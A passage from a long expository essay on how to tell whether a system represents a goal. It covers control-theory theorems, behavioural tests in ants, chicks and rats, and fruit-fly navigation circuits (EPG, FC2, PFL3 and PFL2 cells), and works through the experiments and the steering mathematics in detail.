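Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which works out what to do from a model of the environment and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the goal from behaviour and a model. Their own method works out the model from behaviour and a goal, so the investigator has to supply the goals. In the formal set-up, the agent has access to its goal at every step and doesn't need to remember it.

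More generally, these theorems do not reveal a target because they show that a regulator's internal state or output must vary when something outside it varies. In Conant and Ashby's case, the weather changes, so the heating must change too. The target is the same every day, so the regulator doesn't need a changeable internal state to track it. The target can be built into the machine, as the engine's speed depended on the fixed lengths of the governor's arms. Even the telescope fits this explanation, because its controller needs a model of the target's motion only if the target moves.

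In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the observer chooses the target directly. The observer could narrow the thermostat's good set to 19–21 degrees, or widen it to anything below 30, and this would change only the normative map, not the thermostat, the regulating set or the assigned beliefs. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that the good set might be a designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history.

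They also argue that the observer's choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system's dynamics. This is a good reply to the view that models exist only in the observer's mind. An observer can narrow down the room's temperature from the boiler's state, but can't narrow down anything from the doorstop's, because it has only one. The point is even stronger for Richens and colleagues' agents, since an investigator can check the extracted 0.7 against the door.

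The reply does not work as well for targets. The thermostat stays within the regulating set, but this is compatible with every good set that contains the regulating set. Always using the smallest such set, the regulating set itself, would remove the choice, but then whatever state a system settled into would be its target. In the room with the missing window pane, the boiler runs constantly and the temperature stays at 14 degrees. That combination is a regulating set on its own, so the target would be 14 degrees, although the dial is set to 20.

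Virgo and colleagues mention a biological alternative, in which the good set contains all the states in which the system still exists. This would give organisms a target that does not depend on an observer's preferences. But a cat would then have the same goal when waiting at a mousehole as when asleep, so the goal could not explain why the cat is waiting.

A theorem about stored targets would have to let the target vary and require the system to retain it. Wentworth's reasoning can be adapted to do this. Suppose the taxi driver hears the destination at breakfast but sees the traffic only once she is on the road, with no reminder of where she is going. If her memory were the same for the airport and the station, she would take the same turning for both in any given traffic, and in some traffic that would be wrong for one of them. To always turn correctly, she must therefore have a different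 memory for each destination, though the argument does not show what form the difference takes.

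## Behavioural tests for a represented goal

An investigator can remove whatever an animal is heading for and see where it goes. This leaves the animal, much like the taxi driver, with no reminder of its destination. Investigators have also reversed the effects of animals' actions, and have made animals stop wanting the outcomes those actions produce.

Each of these changes can reveal more than an ordinary disturbance, such as a rabbit swerving left and the dog behind it turning left as well. Premack and Premack (1997) argue in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* that most such adjustments follow automatically from perceiving the change. To say that the dog turns because it believes this will bring it closer to the rabbit is, they write, "a completely gratuitous invocation of belief". They point to patients with parietal cortex damage who could not imagine certain movements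 but made them without difficulty, though they admit that imagining a movement is only roughly comparable to having a belief.

### Ants that run to a missing nest

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages on Saharan salt pans that have almost no landmarks. Its outward path winds, but once it finds food it runs straight home. It does this by keeping a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled, a method known as path integration.

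Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east from its nest and then 40 metres north. The nest is 30 metres west and 40 metres south of the ant, so the straight line home is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres long. Biologists call this distance and direction the *home vector*. If someone picks the ant up and puts it down 100 metres further east, it runs 50 metres in the direction that would have taken it home. It ends up 100 metres east of the nest and starts to search there.

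Nothing at that spot could have attracted the ant. The unfamiliar surroundings do not explain the run either, as a comparison in *The Guidance of Desert Ants by Extended Landmarks* helps to show. An ant caught at a feeder still has its home vector when released elsewhere, but one caught near the nest has a vector close to zero, so it has no homeward run left.

The home vector also affects how ants respond to other cues. In *Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant*, Buehlmann, Hansson and Knaden report that homing ants respond to the smell of a nest only when path integration indicates that they are near home. This matters because they often pass foreign nests, whose smell they do not distinguish from that of their own. According to *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, ants also search less densely after longer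 trips, when the vector is less reliable.

The ants' mistakes are further evidence that something internal guides them. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, found that ants add up their outward path only approximately, which leads to small systematic errors. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) produced much larger errors by changing the length of ants' legs at a feeder 10 metres from the nest. Ants on stilts made of pig bristles ran about 15 metres before they began to search, while ants with shortened legs ran less than 6. The ants apparently measure distance in steps, and took as many as they would have needed with legs of normal length.

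However, a pull-back toy car would also pass the displacement test. Rolling it backwards winds a spring. If a child then carries the car to another table and lets go, it runs forward a distance that depends on how far she rolled it back. The car has stored something about the backward roll, but it isn't steering toward anything.

*Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis* (Andel and Wehner, 2004) reports an experiment that distinguishes the ants from a wind-up toy. Homebound ants had to follow a familiar landmark route from feeder to nest several times in a row. Suppose the nest is 10 metres north of the feeder. By the end of the first trip, the ant's home vector has shrunk to zero. An experimenter carries the ant back to the feeder, and the landmarks lead it another 10 metres north. Its vector now places the nest 10 metres to the south. Ants with this experience ran away from home, whereas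 a toy's spring would have run down.

Even so, the home vector may not be a goal representation. It records where the ant is in relation to the nest, so a displaced ant has a wrong measurement of its own position, like the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor. The target might just be a vector of zero, and an ant that always ran in whatever direction shortened the vector would not need to store that zero.

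Outward trips are better evidence of a stored target. After an ant has returned to the nest and reset its vector to zero, it can recall the vector of a feeder it has visited before and set off in that direction. Its estimate of its own position does not distinguish one feeder from another, so the remembered vector must supply the destination. (Flies that keep searching after an odour plume vanishes raise a similar question about which internal state directs them.)

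### Chicks that chase their food away

The displaced ant keeps running toward a target that isn't there, but this doesn't show whether it knows what running achieves. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested this kind of knowledge in 40 hungry chicks, using an alley where some had to walk away from food to reach it.

The chicks were a few days old and had learned to eat from a particular cup. Photocells tracked each chick along the alley, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The chicks were in two equal groups, and the cup moved half as far as the chick in one group and twice as far in the other.

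If the gap between chick and cup is g, and the chick walks a distance m toward the cup, the slower cup leaves a gap of

g − m + m/2 = g − m/2

and the faster cup leaves a gap of

g − m + 2m = g + m

A chick with the slower cup only had to walk twice as far as usual to reach the food. With the faster cup, every step towards the food widened the gap, so a chick that started 7.6 centimetres away could reach it only by walking 7.6 centimetres in the opposite direction.

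Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute for each trial. In half of each group, the alley's visible surroundings moved along with the cup. The chicks reached the food on these percentages of trials:

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and all visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

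In most of the failures, the chick chased the cup, and some chicks ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the motor off on the last day, every group reached the stationary cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, so weak legs or lack of hunger did not cause the failures.

Hershberger took the results to support Powers's theory. On his reading, a chick selects something it wants to see loom larger, and its legs then move automatically to reduce the error. When the effect of walking is reversed, these movements increase the error instead, as would happen if the handle in Powers's experiments suddenly moved the cursor the wrong way. A chick can therefore approach food skilfully without knowing what its approach achieves.

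One bird, Chick No. 3, did learn to reach the food even though all its surroundings moved twice as far as it did, and it succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall and stepped sideways with its head up until some glitter tape above the cup was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it stopped in the wrong place and lowered its head, it chased the cup away like the others. So it had apparently learned a routine and a signal for when to stop, without correcting its ordinary way of approaching food.

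Chick No. 3 illustrates the risk of false positives, since an animal can pass the test with a routine that reward has strengthened. A machine could also pass if it switched the direction of its output whenever its error kept growing. Hershberger acknowledges that a controller that can reorganise itself could, in principle, correct for the reversal.

Failure is also hard to interpret. Suppose somebody wires a thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. The thermostat fails in the same way as the chicks, although its dial still stores a target of 20 degrees.

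Chicks do better when they have to find a hidden goal. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) tested them in a detour apparatus where they had to lose sight of the goal to reach it. Once round the barrier, the chicks could enter compartments that led toward the goal or away from it, and they tended to choose those that led toward it, even though they couldn't see it. The failures in Hershberger's alley therefore show that a chick's approach to visible food does not depend on knowing that approaching works, but not that the chick cannot represent where its food is.

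### Making the outcome unwanted

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. Under the *belief criterion*, the action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes a particular outcome. Under the *desire criterion*, it must also depend on the animal's desire for that outcome. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of this research, specifies that the animal must want the outcome at the time it chooses.

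A simple formula shows what the criteria require of a rat that presses a lever for food. Let p be the chance of a food pellet if it presses, q the chance if it doesn't, and u how much it currently wants a pellet. The value of pressing is then

(p − q) × u

If a press has a 10 per cent chance of producing a pellet, the rat gets none without pressing, and u is 1, pressing is worth 0.1. It becomes worth nothing if the rat stops wanting pellets (u = 0), or if they arrive just as often without pressing (q = 0.1). A *habit*, in contrast, is a tendency, strengthened by past reward, to press in a certain situation. Neither change affects the habit's strength until the rat has new experience with the lever.

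In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) changed u. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then made half the rats averse to the food they had earned and the other half to the free food. Experimenters usually produce this aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but in *extinction*, meaning the lever no longer delivered anything.

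In two experiments, Adams and Dickinson found that the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. The rats received the two foods on separate days in one experiment, and the foods alternated within each session in the other.

The extinction test is essential. If pressing had still produced the food, a rat could have pressed, tasted something unpleasant and gradually stopped. That would show only that bad consequences weaken a habit. In extinction, pressing produces no food, so the rat has to combine what it learned at the lever (pressing brings this food) with what it learned later (this food is now unpleasant).

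The free food controls for another possible explanation, that illness makes rats generally less active or less interested in eating. Both groups had developed an aversion to a food, and they differed only in whether it was the food they had earned by pressing or the free food. Adams and Dickinson later checked that the two aversions were of comparable strength.

A later version of the experiment compares two actions in the same animal. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a rat that presses a lever for food pellets and pulls a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter lets the rat have its fill of one reward and then tests both actions. A rat that is generally less hungry should do less of both actions, so a drop in only the action that produced the devalued reward is more informative.

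The same article describes *contingency degradation*, which changes q. After a rat has learned to press for pellets, the experimenter also delivers pellets when it hasn't pressed. If the rat presses less, its behaviour depends on whether pressing makes a difference. This bears on the belief criterion more directly than devaluation does. It is also a milder change than Hershberger's alley, because it removes the effect of an action instead of reversing it. Devaluation mainly tests the desire criterion, but it also bears on belief, since the food's new value can affect pressing only if the rat has retained some link between pressing and the food.

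A rat can pass a devaluation test without representing a goal. For example, it might avoid the lever because the lever itself has become a signal for unpleasant food. Dickinson and colleagues (1996) controlled for this by training rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When they devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. An aversion to the pole alone could not explain this, because both actions used the same pole.

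The link between action and food might also be an association rather than anything like reasoning. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) describe theories in which thinking of an outcome brings to mind an action that has produced it, and others in which considering an action brings to mind its outcome. They argue that associative theories can account for decisions that people usually explain by beliefs and desires. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the rat has encoded the outcome and that the outcome's current value affects what the rat does, but it doesn't show what kind of process connects the outcome to the action.

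### One movement, two mechanisms

The amount of training can change the result of a devaluation test. Adams (1982) found that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 rewards, but not if they had earned 500. The second group kept pressing in extinction even though they would no longer eat the food. The two groups' presses may look identical, and both groups would pass a test that only measured whether rats press a lever for food.

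Brain lesions separate the two modes more clearly. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged one of two neighbouring regions in the front of the rat's cortex. Rats with prelimbic damage ignored devaluation even after little training, while rats with infralimbic damage still responded to it after extensive training. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) found that damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region beneath the cortex, also prevented habits from taking over. A year later, they and a colleague showed that damage to part of the dorsomedial striatum had the opposite effect.

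Coutureau and Killcross also temporarily inactivated the infralimbic region in overtrained rats, and the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. They must have kept their knowledge of what pressing produced, even though it no longer controlled their behaviour. A rat that fails the devaluation test may therefore still have an internal state that represents the outcome.

Researchers disagree about whether these modes are separate mechanisms. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, treat reflexes, habits and goal-directed actions as levels of a single hierarchy that all work on the same principle. The lesion results are compatible with this view, because damage can remove one level and spare another. But the theory has to explain why inactivating the infralimbic region restores an ability that practice had hidden.

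The effect of practice is harder to reproduce in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported that people who had practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with one day of practice did not. But in five experiments, de Wit and colleagues (2018) failed to induce habits through extra training. Pool and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered study in four laboratories and found no overall effect of the amount of training.

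These failures do not undermine devaluation as a test for goals, but they make it risky to infer a habit from long practice alone. Inferring a habit from insensitivity to devaluation is also risky, because a participant who misunderstood the instructions or still wanted the snack would respond the same way.

Insects can show a similar change with practice. Mizunami and colleagues (2019) taught crickets to associate a smell with water. After minimal training, crickets that had drunk their fill no longer responded to the smell, but after extended training, sated crickets still responded. This suggests that the early response depends on the current value of water. The experiment does not test the belief criterion, because the water followed the smell whatever the cricket did.

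### Poor learning and innate goals

An animal may fail one of these tests because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) gives an example from Dickinson's research. An experimenter might make hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much they want sugar solution and therefore how hard they work for it. The rats' behaviour changes only if they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they seem to fail the desire criterion, but only because they have not learned what the solution is worth to them when thirsty.

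The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff raised a related objection about Hershberger's chicks. The birds reached the food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching it worked. Heyes and Dickinson answered with data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. They then made pecking cancel the food. The bird gradually stopped pecking, and the food returned. The bird then began to peck again, and went through two full cycles in 40 trials.

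The return of the food made the signal attractive again, which restarted the pigeon's pecking. If the pigeon had been acting on a belief about pecking, the food's return should have taught it not to peck. This is strong evidence about the pigeon, but the evidence about the chicks is less clear. Chicks that chased a cup moving on its own first improved and then got worse, which Hershberger attributed to a conflict between going to the glitter tape and going to the food.

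Allen also objected to settling on a criterion before comparing many different cases. In *Intentionality* (Allen, 1995), he gives the example of gold, which early chemists identified by its colour, density and hardness. Defining gold by those properties before anyone understood atomic structure would have been a mistake. Similarly, a definition based on how rats learn to press levers might exclude animals whose goals are innate.

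Heyes and Dickinson reply that evolution can make an animal's behaviour fit its usual surroundings without giving the animal reasons for what it does. Investigators therefore have to test the animal where the usual relations between action and outcome no longer hold. Heyes and Dickinson also worry that, if no result could count against explanations that appeal to reasons, people will apply them to sunflowers turning toward the light.

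They are right that usefulness in the wild is not enough, but their criteria are stricter than a goal representation requires. An internal state can represent a target and guide an animal toward it even if the animal doesn't know why its actions work. An ant may not know that running brings it closer to a feeder, but a remembered vector can determine where it runs. Testing for an innate goal of this kind would require changing the state that may hold the target without changing the animal's estimate of its own position.

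## Finding a goal signal in the fruit fly's brain

It is hard to change an ant's remembered destination without also disturbing its sense of where it is. In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, researchers can come close to changing the goal alone. They can record from a single type of nerve cell, switch it on with light or block its output, and they have a wiring diagram of the circuit that steers a walking fly. With these tools, they have found activity that correlates with the direction a fly is trying to walk in, separated that direction from the one it is facing, imposed a new goal direction, and blocked parts of the circuit.

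### Holding an arbitrary bearing

A hungry, overheated fly that can see only one distant landmark will often walk in a straight line at a fixed angle to it, a behaviour called menotaxis. The angle seems arbitrary and differs from fly to fly. A simple reflex to approach the landmark would not explain why one fly keeps it 70 degrees to its left and another keeps it behind and to the right.

In *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal to guide oriented navigation*, Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019) studied this behaviour in the laboratory. In experiments of this kind, researchers fix a fly above a small ball that floats on air, so that its legs turn the ball while its body stays still. A screen around the fly shows a bright vertical bar. When the fly turns left, a computer moves the bar to the right, as the sun would appear to move. The flies kept to one bearing for hundreds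 of body lengths.

Walking straight does not show that a fly controls its direction, because a fly whose legs moved evenly would also go straight. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* quotes Gaby Maimon, who led the research, on the need to rule out that the flies were going straight by chance. Researchers can test this by suddenly moving the bar by 90 degrees, a disturbance that shows the fly what it would see if somebody had turned it. The fly typically slows down, turns, and goes back to its old bearing. The flies also pass Powers's test of blocking the system's sensing. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) report in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* that flies walk in circles without the bar.

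The fly senses its heading with the help of *EPG cells*, which form a ring in the centre of its brain. At any moment, the cells in one part of the ring are more active than the rest. This "bump" of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, like the needle of a compass. Each fly learns its own match between the bump's position and a landmark, so when the bar is straight ahead, the bump may be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another.

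Green and colleagues artificially moved the bump while flies were walking along their chosen bearings. The flies turned in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position, although neither the bar nor the fly's body had moved beforehand. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) describes one way to move the bump. Cells called PEN1 normally relay the fly's turning speed to the EPG cells. Researchers give the PEN1 cells a receptor for the chemical ATP, and a puff of ATP then moves the bump as if the fly had turned.

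Like the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor, this shows an internal measurement, here the fly's heading, but not what determines where the bump should be.

### Telling the goal from the heading

A fly on course is facing its goal direction, so a cell that tracks its heading will also appear to track its goal. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, had this problem with *FC2 cells*. These cells lie in the fan-shaped body, a part of the brain made up of side-by-side columns. Like the EPG cells, they have a bump of activity, and theirs moves left and right across the columns. Over whole recordings, the bar's position had a correlation of 0.88 with the EPG bump and 0.61 with the FC2 bump. Either bump could therefore have been tracking the heading, the goal, or a mixture of the two.

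To separate them, the researchers abruptly moved the bar by 90 degrees while the fly was walking straight, then held it still for two seconds before returning control to the fly. During those two seconds, the fly's apparent heading was off by 90 degrees, but its goal had presumably not changed. On average, the EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees (14 trials, 5 flies), while the FC2 bump did not measurably move (17 trials, 7 flies).

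The samples are small because the selection was strict. The jump had to interrupt a long straight walk, and the fly had to return to within 30 degrees of its old heading, because a fly that didn't return might have changed its goal. Only 7 per cent of trials met these and two other requirements. The result was much the same when Mussells Pires and colleagues dropped the requirements about behaviour and analysed 59 per cent of trials, so the selection probably did not produce the result.

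The researchers found that the FC2 bump sometimes moved quickly at other times, which counts against the explanation that it stayed put for two seconds because it responds slowly. FC2 activity could also be a record of where the fly has recently been heading, and this is harder to rule out. Most of the analyses defined the goal as the average heading during a straight walk, and the jump experiment defined it as the heading just before the jump. A record of recent headings would match either definition even if it didn't guide the fly, so researchers have to change FC2 activity to show that it does.

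### Setting the direction with a laser

Mussells Pires and colleagues gave the FC2 cells a protein that activates them in response to light. They aimed a laser at one of two sites in the fan-shaped body, about half its width apart. If the full width represents a full circle of directions, the two sites should correspond to nearly opposite goals. The laser alternated between the sites, stimulating each for 30 seconds with a minute's rest in between.

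The flies tended to adopt one heading when the laser was on the first site and another when it was on the second. In 16 flies, the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average. The researchers had expected about 180 degrees from the rough spacing of the sites, or 173 from their measured positions. In ten control flies that lacked the light-sensitive protein, FC2 activity did not measurably change, and the headings for the two sites overlapped more.

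The flies turned until they reached a particular heading and then held it, and they took longer if they started further from it. If the laser had simply triggered turning, they should have kept circling for 30 seconds. They also walked faster when facing the predicted direction, as flies normally do when on course.

When a given site was stimulated, each fly held a fairly consistent angle to the bar, but the angle differed between flies, so the stimulation did not simply attract flies to a certain position of the bar. This makes sense if the FC2 cells specify a direction relative to the fly's own compass, which each fly matches to the bar differently.

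Moving the FC2 bump is therefore more like turning a thermostat's dial than warming its sensor. This comparison assumes that the laser did not shift the compass. The researchers did not check this directly, because they imaged only the FC2 cells during stimulation. However, FC2 cells receive their inputs and send their outputs within the fan-shaped body, so their wiring gives no obvious reason to expect that stimulating them would shift the compass. The laser also had less effect on flies that were standing still, so an FC2 signal apparently guides turning only when the rest of the nervous system is ready for walking.

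This intervention alone does not show that the FC2 signal is a target, because changing the constant in a steady-push loop would have a similar effect. To find out whether the fly's brain compares its goal with its heading, researchers had to trace the two signals to the cells that receive both.

### How the circuit produces a turn

Those cells are called *PFL3 cells*, and a fly has 24 of them. Half send their output to the right side of the brain's steering regions, and half to the left. Mussells Pires and colleagues recorded from individual PFL3 cells and found that each fired most at a preferred heading. How strongly it fired there depended on the fly's goal. They described a cell's firing rate as

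firing rate = f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

where H is the fly's heading, G is its goal direction, and H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal that excite the cell most. The number d is the relative strength of the goal input, about 0.63 in their data, and f is a curve that rises more steeply as the input grows. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the averaged recordings, but only about 30 per cent of the variation from moment to moment.

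A simplified version shows how such cells can steer. Measure angles clockwise, as on a compass, so that a positive G − H means that the goal is to the fly's right. The cells form twelve pairs, one for each column of the fan-shaped body, and each pair has one right cell and one left cell. Let p be the goal direction that a column prefers. Both cells in the pair receive the same goal input, but the right cell prefers headings about 67.5 degrees to the left of p, and the left cell prefers headings about 67.5 degrees to the right. With d set to 1 for simplicity, their inputs are

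right cell: cos(H − p + 67.5°) + cos(G − p)

left cell: cos(H − p − 67.5°) + cos(G − p)

If firing were simply proportional to input, the circuit could not steer. Across the twelve columns, the positive and negative values of each cosine would cancel, and the two sides would always have equal totals. The curve f prevents this. A convenient stand-in for f is to add 2 to the input, which keeps it from going negative, and square the result. After multiplying out, the terms that involve only the heading or only the goal have the same total on both sides. One term involves both. For a right cell it is

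2 cos(H − p + 67.5°) cos(G − p) = cos(G − H − 67.5°) + cos(G + H + 67.5° − 2p)

The last part cancels across the columns. The average right cell is left with cos(G − H − 67.5°), and by the same steps the average left cell is left with cos(G − H + 67.5°). If the fly turns according to the difference between right and left, then

turn signal = cos(G − H − 67.5°) − cos(G − H + 67.5°) = 2 sin 67.5° × sin(G − H) ≈ 1.85 sin(G − H)

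Suppose a fly's goal is due east, at 90 degrees, and it is heading at 60. The goal is 30 degrees to its right. The right cells contribute cos(−37.5°), or 0.79, and the left cells contribute cos(97.5°), or −0.13. A negative number means firing below the baseline both sides share. The difference is 0.92, so the fly turns right. When it reaches 90 degrees, both sides contribute 0.38, so it stops turning.

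| Goal relative to heading | Right cells | Left cells | Turn signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 10° to the right | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 30° to the right | 0.79 | −0.13 | 0.92 |
| 90° to the right | 0.92 | −0.92 | 1.85 |
| 170° to the right | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0.32 |
| Directly behind | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |

Mussells Pires and colleagues built a full model from the measured firing curve and the preferred directions in the wiring diagram. The model also produced a roughly sine-shaped turn signal. This signal reached zero at the goal heading, with a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees across all goal directions.

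Recordings from the flies agreed well with the model. When the right side became more active than the left, the fly turned right about a tenth of a second later. Stimulating the cells' endings on one side made flies turn toward that side on 92 per cent of trials. Stimulating a similar-looking cell type with different connections had no such effect. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) independently found a roughly sine-shaped difference between the two sides in 23 flies.

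The circuit therefore has the parts of a comparison loop. The EPG cells supply the measured heading, the FC2 cells supply the target heading, and the difference between right and left PFL3 activity is the error signal. Doubling the turn signal makes the fly turn harder but does not change the heading it settles on, whereas changing the gain in a steady-push loop would change where the system settles.

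### Facing the wrong way

The sine makes the turn signal too weak when the fly faces away from its goal. The signal is zero at 180 degrees, just as it is at the goal, and it is as weak at 170 degrees as at 10. Engineers call this *false nulling*. The fly would not stay at 180 degrees forever, because any small movement to one side would produce a signal that turned it further in that direction, but it would start turning very slowly when it had the furthest to go.

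Westeinde and colleagues measured how fast 46 flies turned at different angles from their goals. The flies turned quickly even when facing directly away from their goals, which PFL3 cells alone cannot explain. They turned no more slowly after the scene jumped by 180 degrees than after it jumped by 90.

*PFL2 cells* receive nearly all the same inputs as PFL3 cells, but their heading input is shifted by 180 degrees. By the same derivation, their total activity varies with cos(G − H − 180°), or −cos(G − H), so it is lowest when the fly faces its goal and highest when it faces directly away. Each PFL2 cell sends its output to both sides of the brain, so it cannot favour a left or a right turn. Westeinde and colleagues propose that PFL2 cells raise the gain by pushing a later set of steering cells into a range where they amplify any difference between the two sides.

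For example, suppose the gain is 3 − 2 cos(G − H), so that it rises from 1 at the goal to 5 in the opposite direction. This gain increases the turn signal from 0.32 to 0.33 at 10 degrees from the goal, and from 0.32 to 1.6 at 170 degrees. The signal is still zero at exactly 180 degrees, but even a tiny deviation from there now produces a turn five times as strong as it would without the gain.

In 33 flies, PFL2 activity was lowest near the goal and highest in the opposite direction. Stimulating the cells generally made the 12 flies tested turn, often in an unpredictable direction, and made those walking forward step backward. Eleven control flies lacked the receptor needed for stimulation. The unpredictable direction fits the idea that PFL2 cells change how hard a fly turns, while other cells determine the direction.

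In the researchers' model, a fly that always steered with high gain overshot the goal and swung from side to side, so extra gain is safest when the error is large.

### Blocking parts of the circuit

Stimulating a cell shows what it can do when forced to be active. To test whether a fly normally relies on the cell, researchers can silence it. Mussells Pires and colleagues did this with a memory task. For 30 seconds, air blew on the fly from a fixed direction in its virtual world, and the fly turned to face it. Then the air stopped and the bar jumped by 180 degrees. Flies usually turned back to the direction the wind had come from, although they could no longer feel it. Each fly had to do this for six wind directions.

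Flies with blocked EPG cells still turned into the wind while it was blowing, but they did not return to that direction afterwards. A fly therefore needs its compass to return to a remembered direction, but not to turn toward a wind it can feel.

The effect of silencing PFL3 cells was smaller. The available genetic methods reached only about 10 of the 24 cells, so the researchers expected the rest to let the flies find most directions. Out of six directions, the treated flies returned correctly to 0.55 to 1.33 fewer than control flies did. The model predicted a loss of this size if 7 to 17 cells were silent.

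This agreement is encouraging, but the result is less secure than those of the stimulation experiments. The main version of the experiment gave P values of 0.04 in one run and less than 0.000001 in another. A different genetic line gave 0.07, a different method of blocking the cells gave 0.15, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. In the second run, the treated flies were also worse at facing the wind while it was blowing, so they may have had general trouble steering. Mussells Pires and colleagues addressed this by selecting flies whose errors were within the same range while the wind blew, and the treated flies still did worse after it stopped.

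### The way back to a vanished odour

These experiments did not test what happens when FC2 cells are silent, but Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) did in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, a study of how flies follow a smell. They put flies on a floating ball in the dark, with a nozzle that blew air from a fixed direction in the virtual world. When a fly walked into an invisible corridor 50 millimetres wide, the air began to smell of apple cider vinegar.

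The flies followed one edge of the corridor, repeatedly leaving the smell and coming back. Some excursions took them hundreds of millimetres away, through clean air with no clue to where the smell was. They could use the wind to orient themselves, but not to tell which way to go. Even so, they came back by a shorter and more direct path than their path out. Simulated flies that made the same turns and runs in random order took much longer routes.

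To test whether memory guided the return, the researchers let flies follow a corridor slanted at 45 degrees to the wind for ten minutes, then removed it while a fly was outside. The flies headed in the direction that had previously brought them back to the odour, and kept to it even when it took them hundreds of millimetres from where they had last met the odour. This direction differed from the upwind direction they had favoured before finding the corridor, so it was not a general preference for walking into the wind.

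The flies seem to have remembered a direction rather than a place. Unlike the ants, which searched around the supposed position of their nest, the flies did not search around the point where they last encountered the odour. Experience could change the remembered direction quickly. One training session, in which flies received the odour when they happened to walk a different way, was enough to help them follow a corridor with the opposite slant. When flies received bursts of odour unrelated to where they were walking, the directional preference soon faded.

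Siliciano and colleagues then recorded EPG and FC2 cells together in six flies that were following an odour corridor whose edge sometimes moved. Before the flies met the odour, the two bumps mostly pointed the same way. When a fly first left the odour, its FC2 bump still followed its heading. The bump then began to point toward the edge of the corridor, several seconds before the fly turned that way.

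In the experiment with the jumping bar, the heading changed while the FC2 signal stayed where it was, but here the FC2 signal changed first and the heading followed. A record of the fly's recent headings would not point toward a turn the fly had yet to make. Silencing the FC2 cells also made the flies significantly worse at following the odour, as did silencing the EPG cells.

The recordings come from flies whose corridor moved by a few millimetres, so we can only infer that the same signal guided the long walks after the corridor had vanished. Inside the odour, the FC2 bump followed the fly's current heading, so its position doesn't always represent a goal. Siliciano and colleagues suggest that the odour suppresses the inputs that carry the memory and lets heading signals control the bump.

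The direction to the edge is also only a means to an end, since the flies use the edge to make their way toward the source of the smell. FC2 activity specifies where to steer, and nothing in these experiments shows that it represents food. Even so, it is a much better candidate for a goal representation than anything in Watt's governor. On function-based theories, it helps that PFL3 cells use the signal as a direction and that a fly can fail to reach the heading it specifies. (Whether a fly feels anything when it fails is a separate question.)

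### Where the direction comes from

The contact behind a thermostat's dial both stores the target and takes part in the comparison, but in a brain these could be separate jobs. Mussells Pires and colleagues noticed that the FC2 bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged. They suggest that the goal could be stored in the strengths of the connections to the FC2 cells, or in some chemical state within those cells that calcium imaging would not detect. Siliciano and colleagues also propose that the connections store the return direction, but neither group has shown this. Westeinde and colleagues add that dozens of other cell types in the fan-shaped body have anatomy suited to representing a goal.

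Wherever the goal is, it can last much longer than early experiments suggested, as those followed flies for only minutes or hours. Weisman and colleagues report in a preprint that they kept tethered flies alive on floating balls for a week or more by feeding them drops of sugar solution, and that many travelled in roughly the same direction for days. In a separate group of 19 flies, the bar jumped by 90 degrees every hour, and most flies corrected for most of the jumps.

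The researchers also switched the bar off for some nights, leaving 29 flies in darkness for twelve hours. The flies walked in circles, but in the morning they set off in much the same direction as the day before. The directions on the two days differed by 28.6 degrees on average, compared with 23.9 degrees when the bar had stayed on overnight. If the flies had chosen directions at random, the difference would have averaged about 90 degrees.

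Some flies also spent half a day or more going another way before they returned to their usual direction. Returning to a direction after darkness and detours is what one would expect if the fly had stored a target, but nobody has yet found that target in the brain. The researchers have not managed to silence the compass cells for days at a time. The compass's match with the bar can also shift within half an hour, so a direction stored in compass coordinates should become wrong overnight unless the match is unusually stable in these flies or the goal shifts with it.

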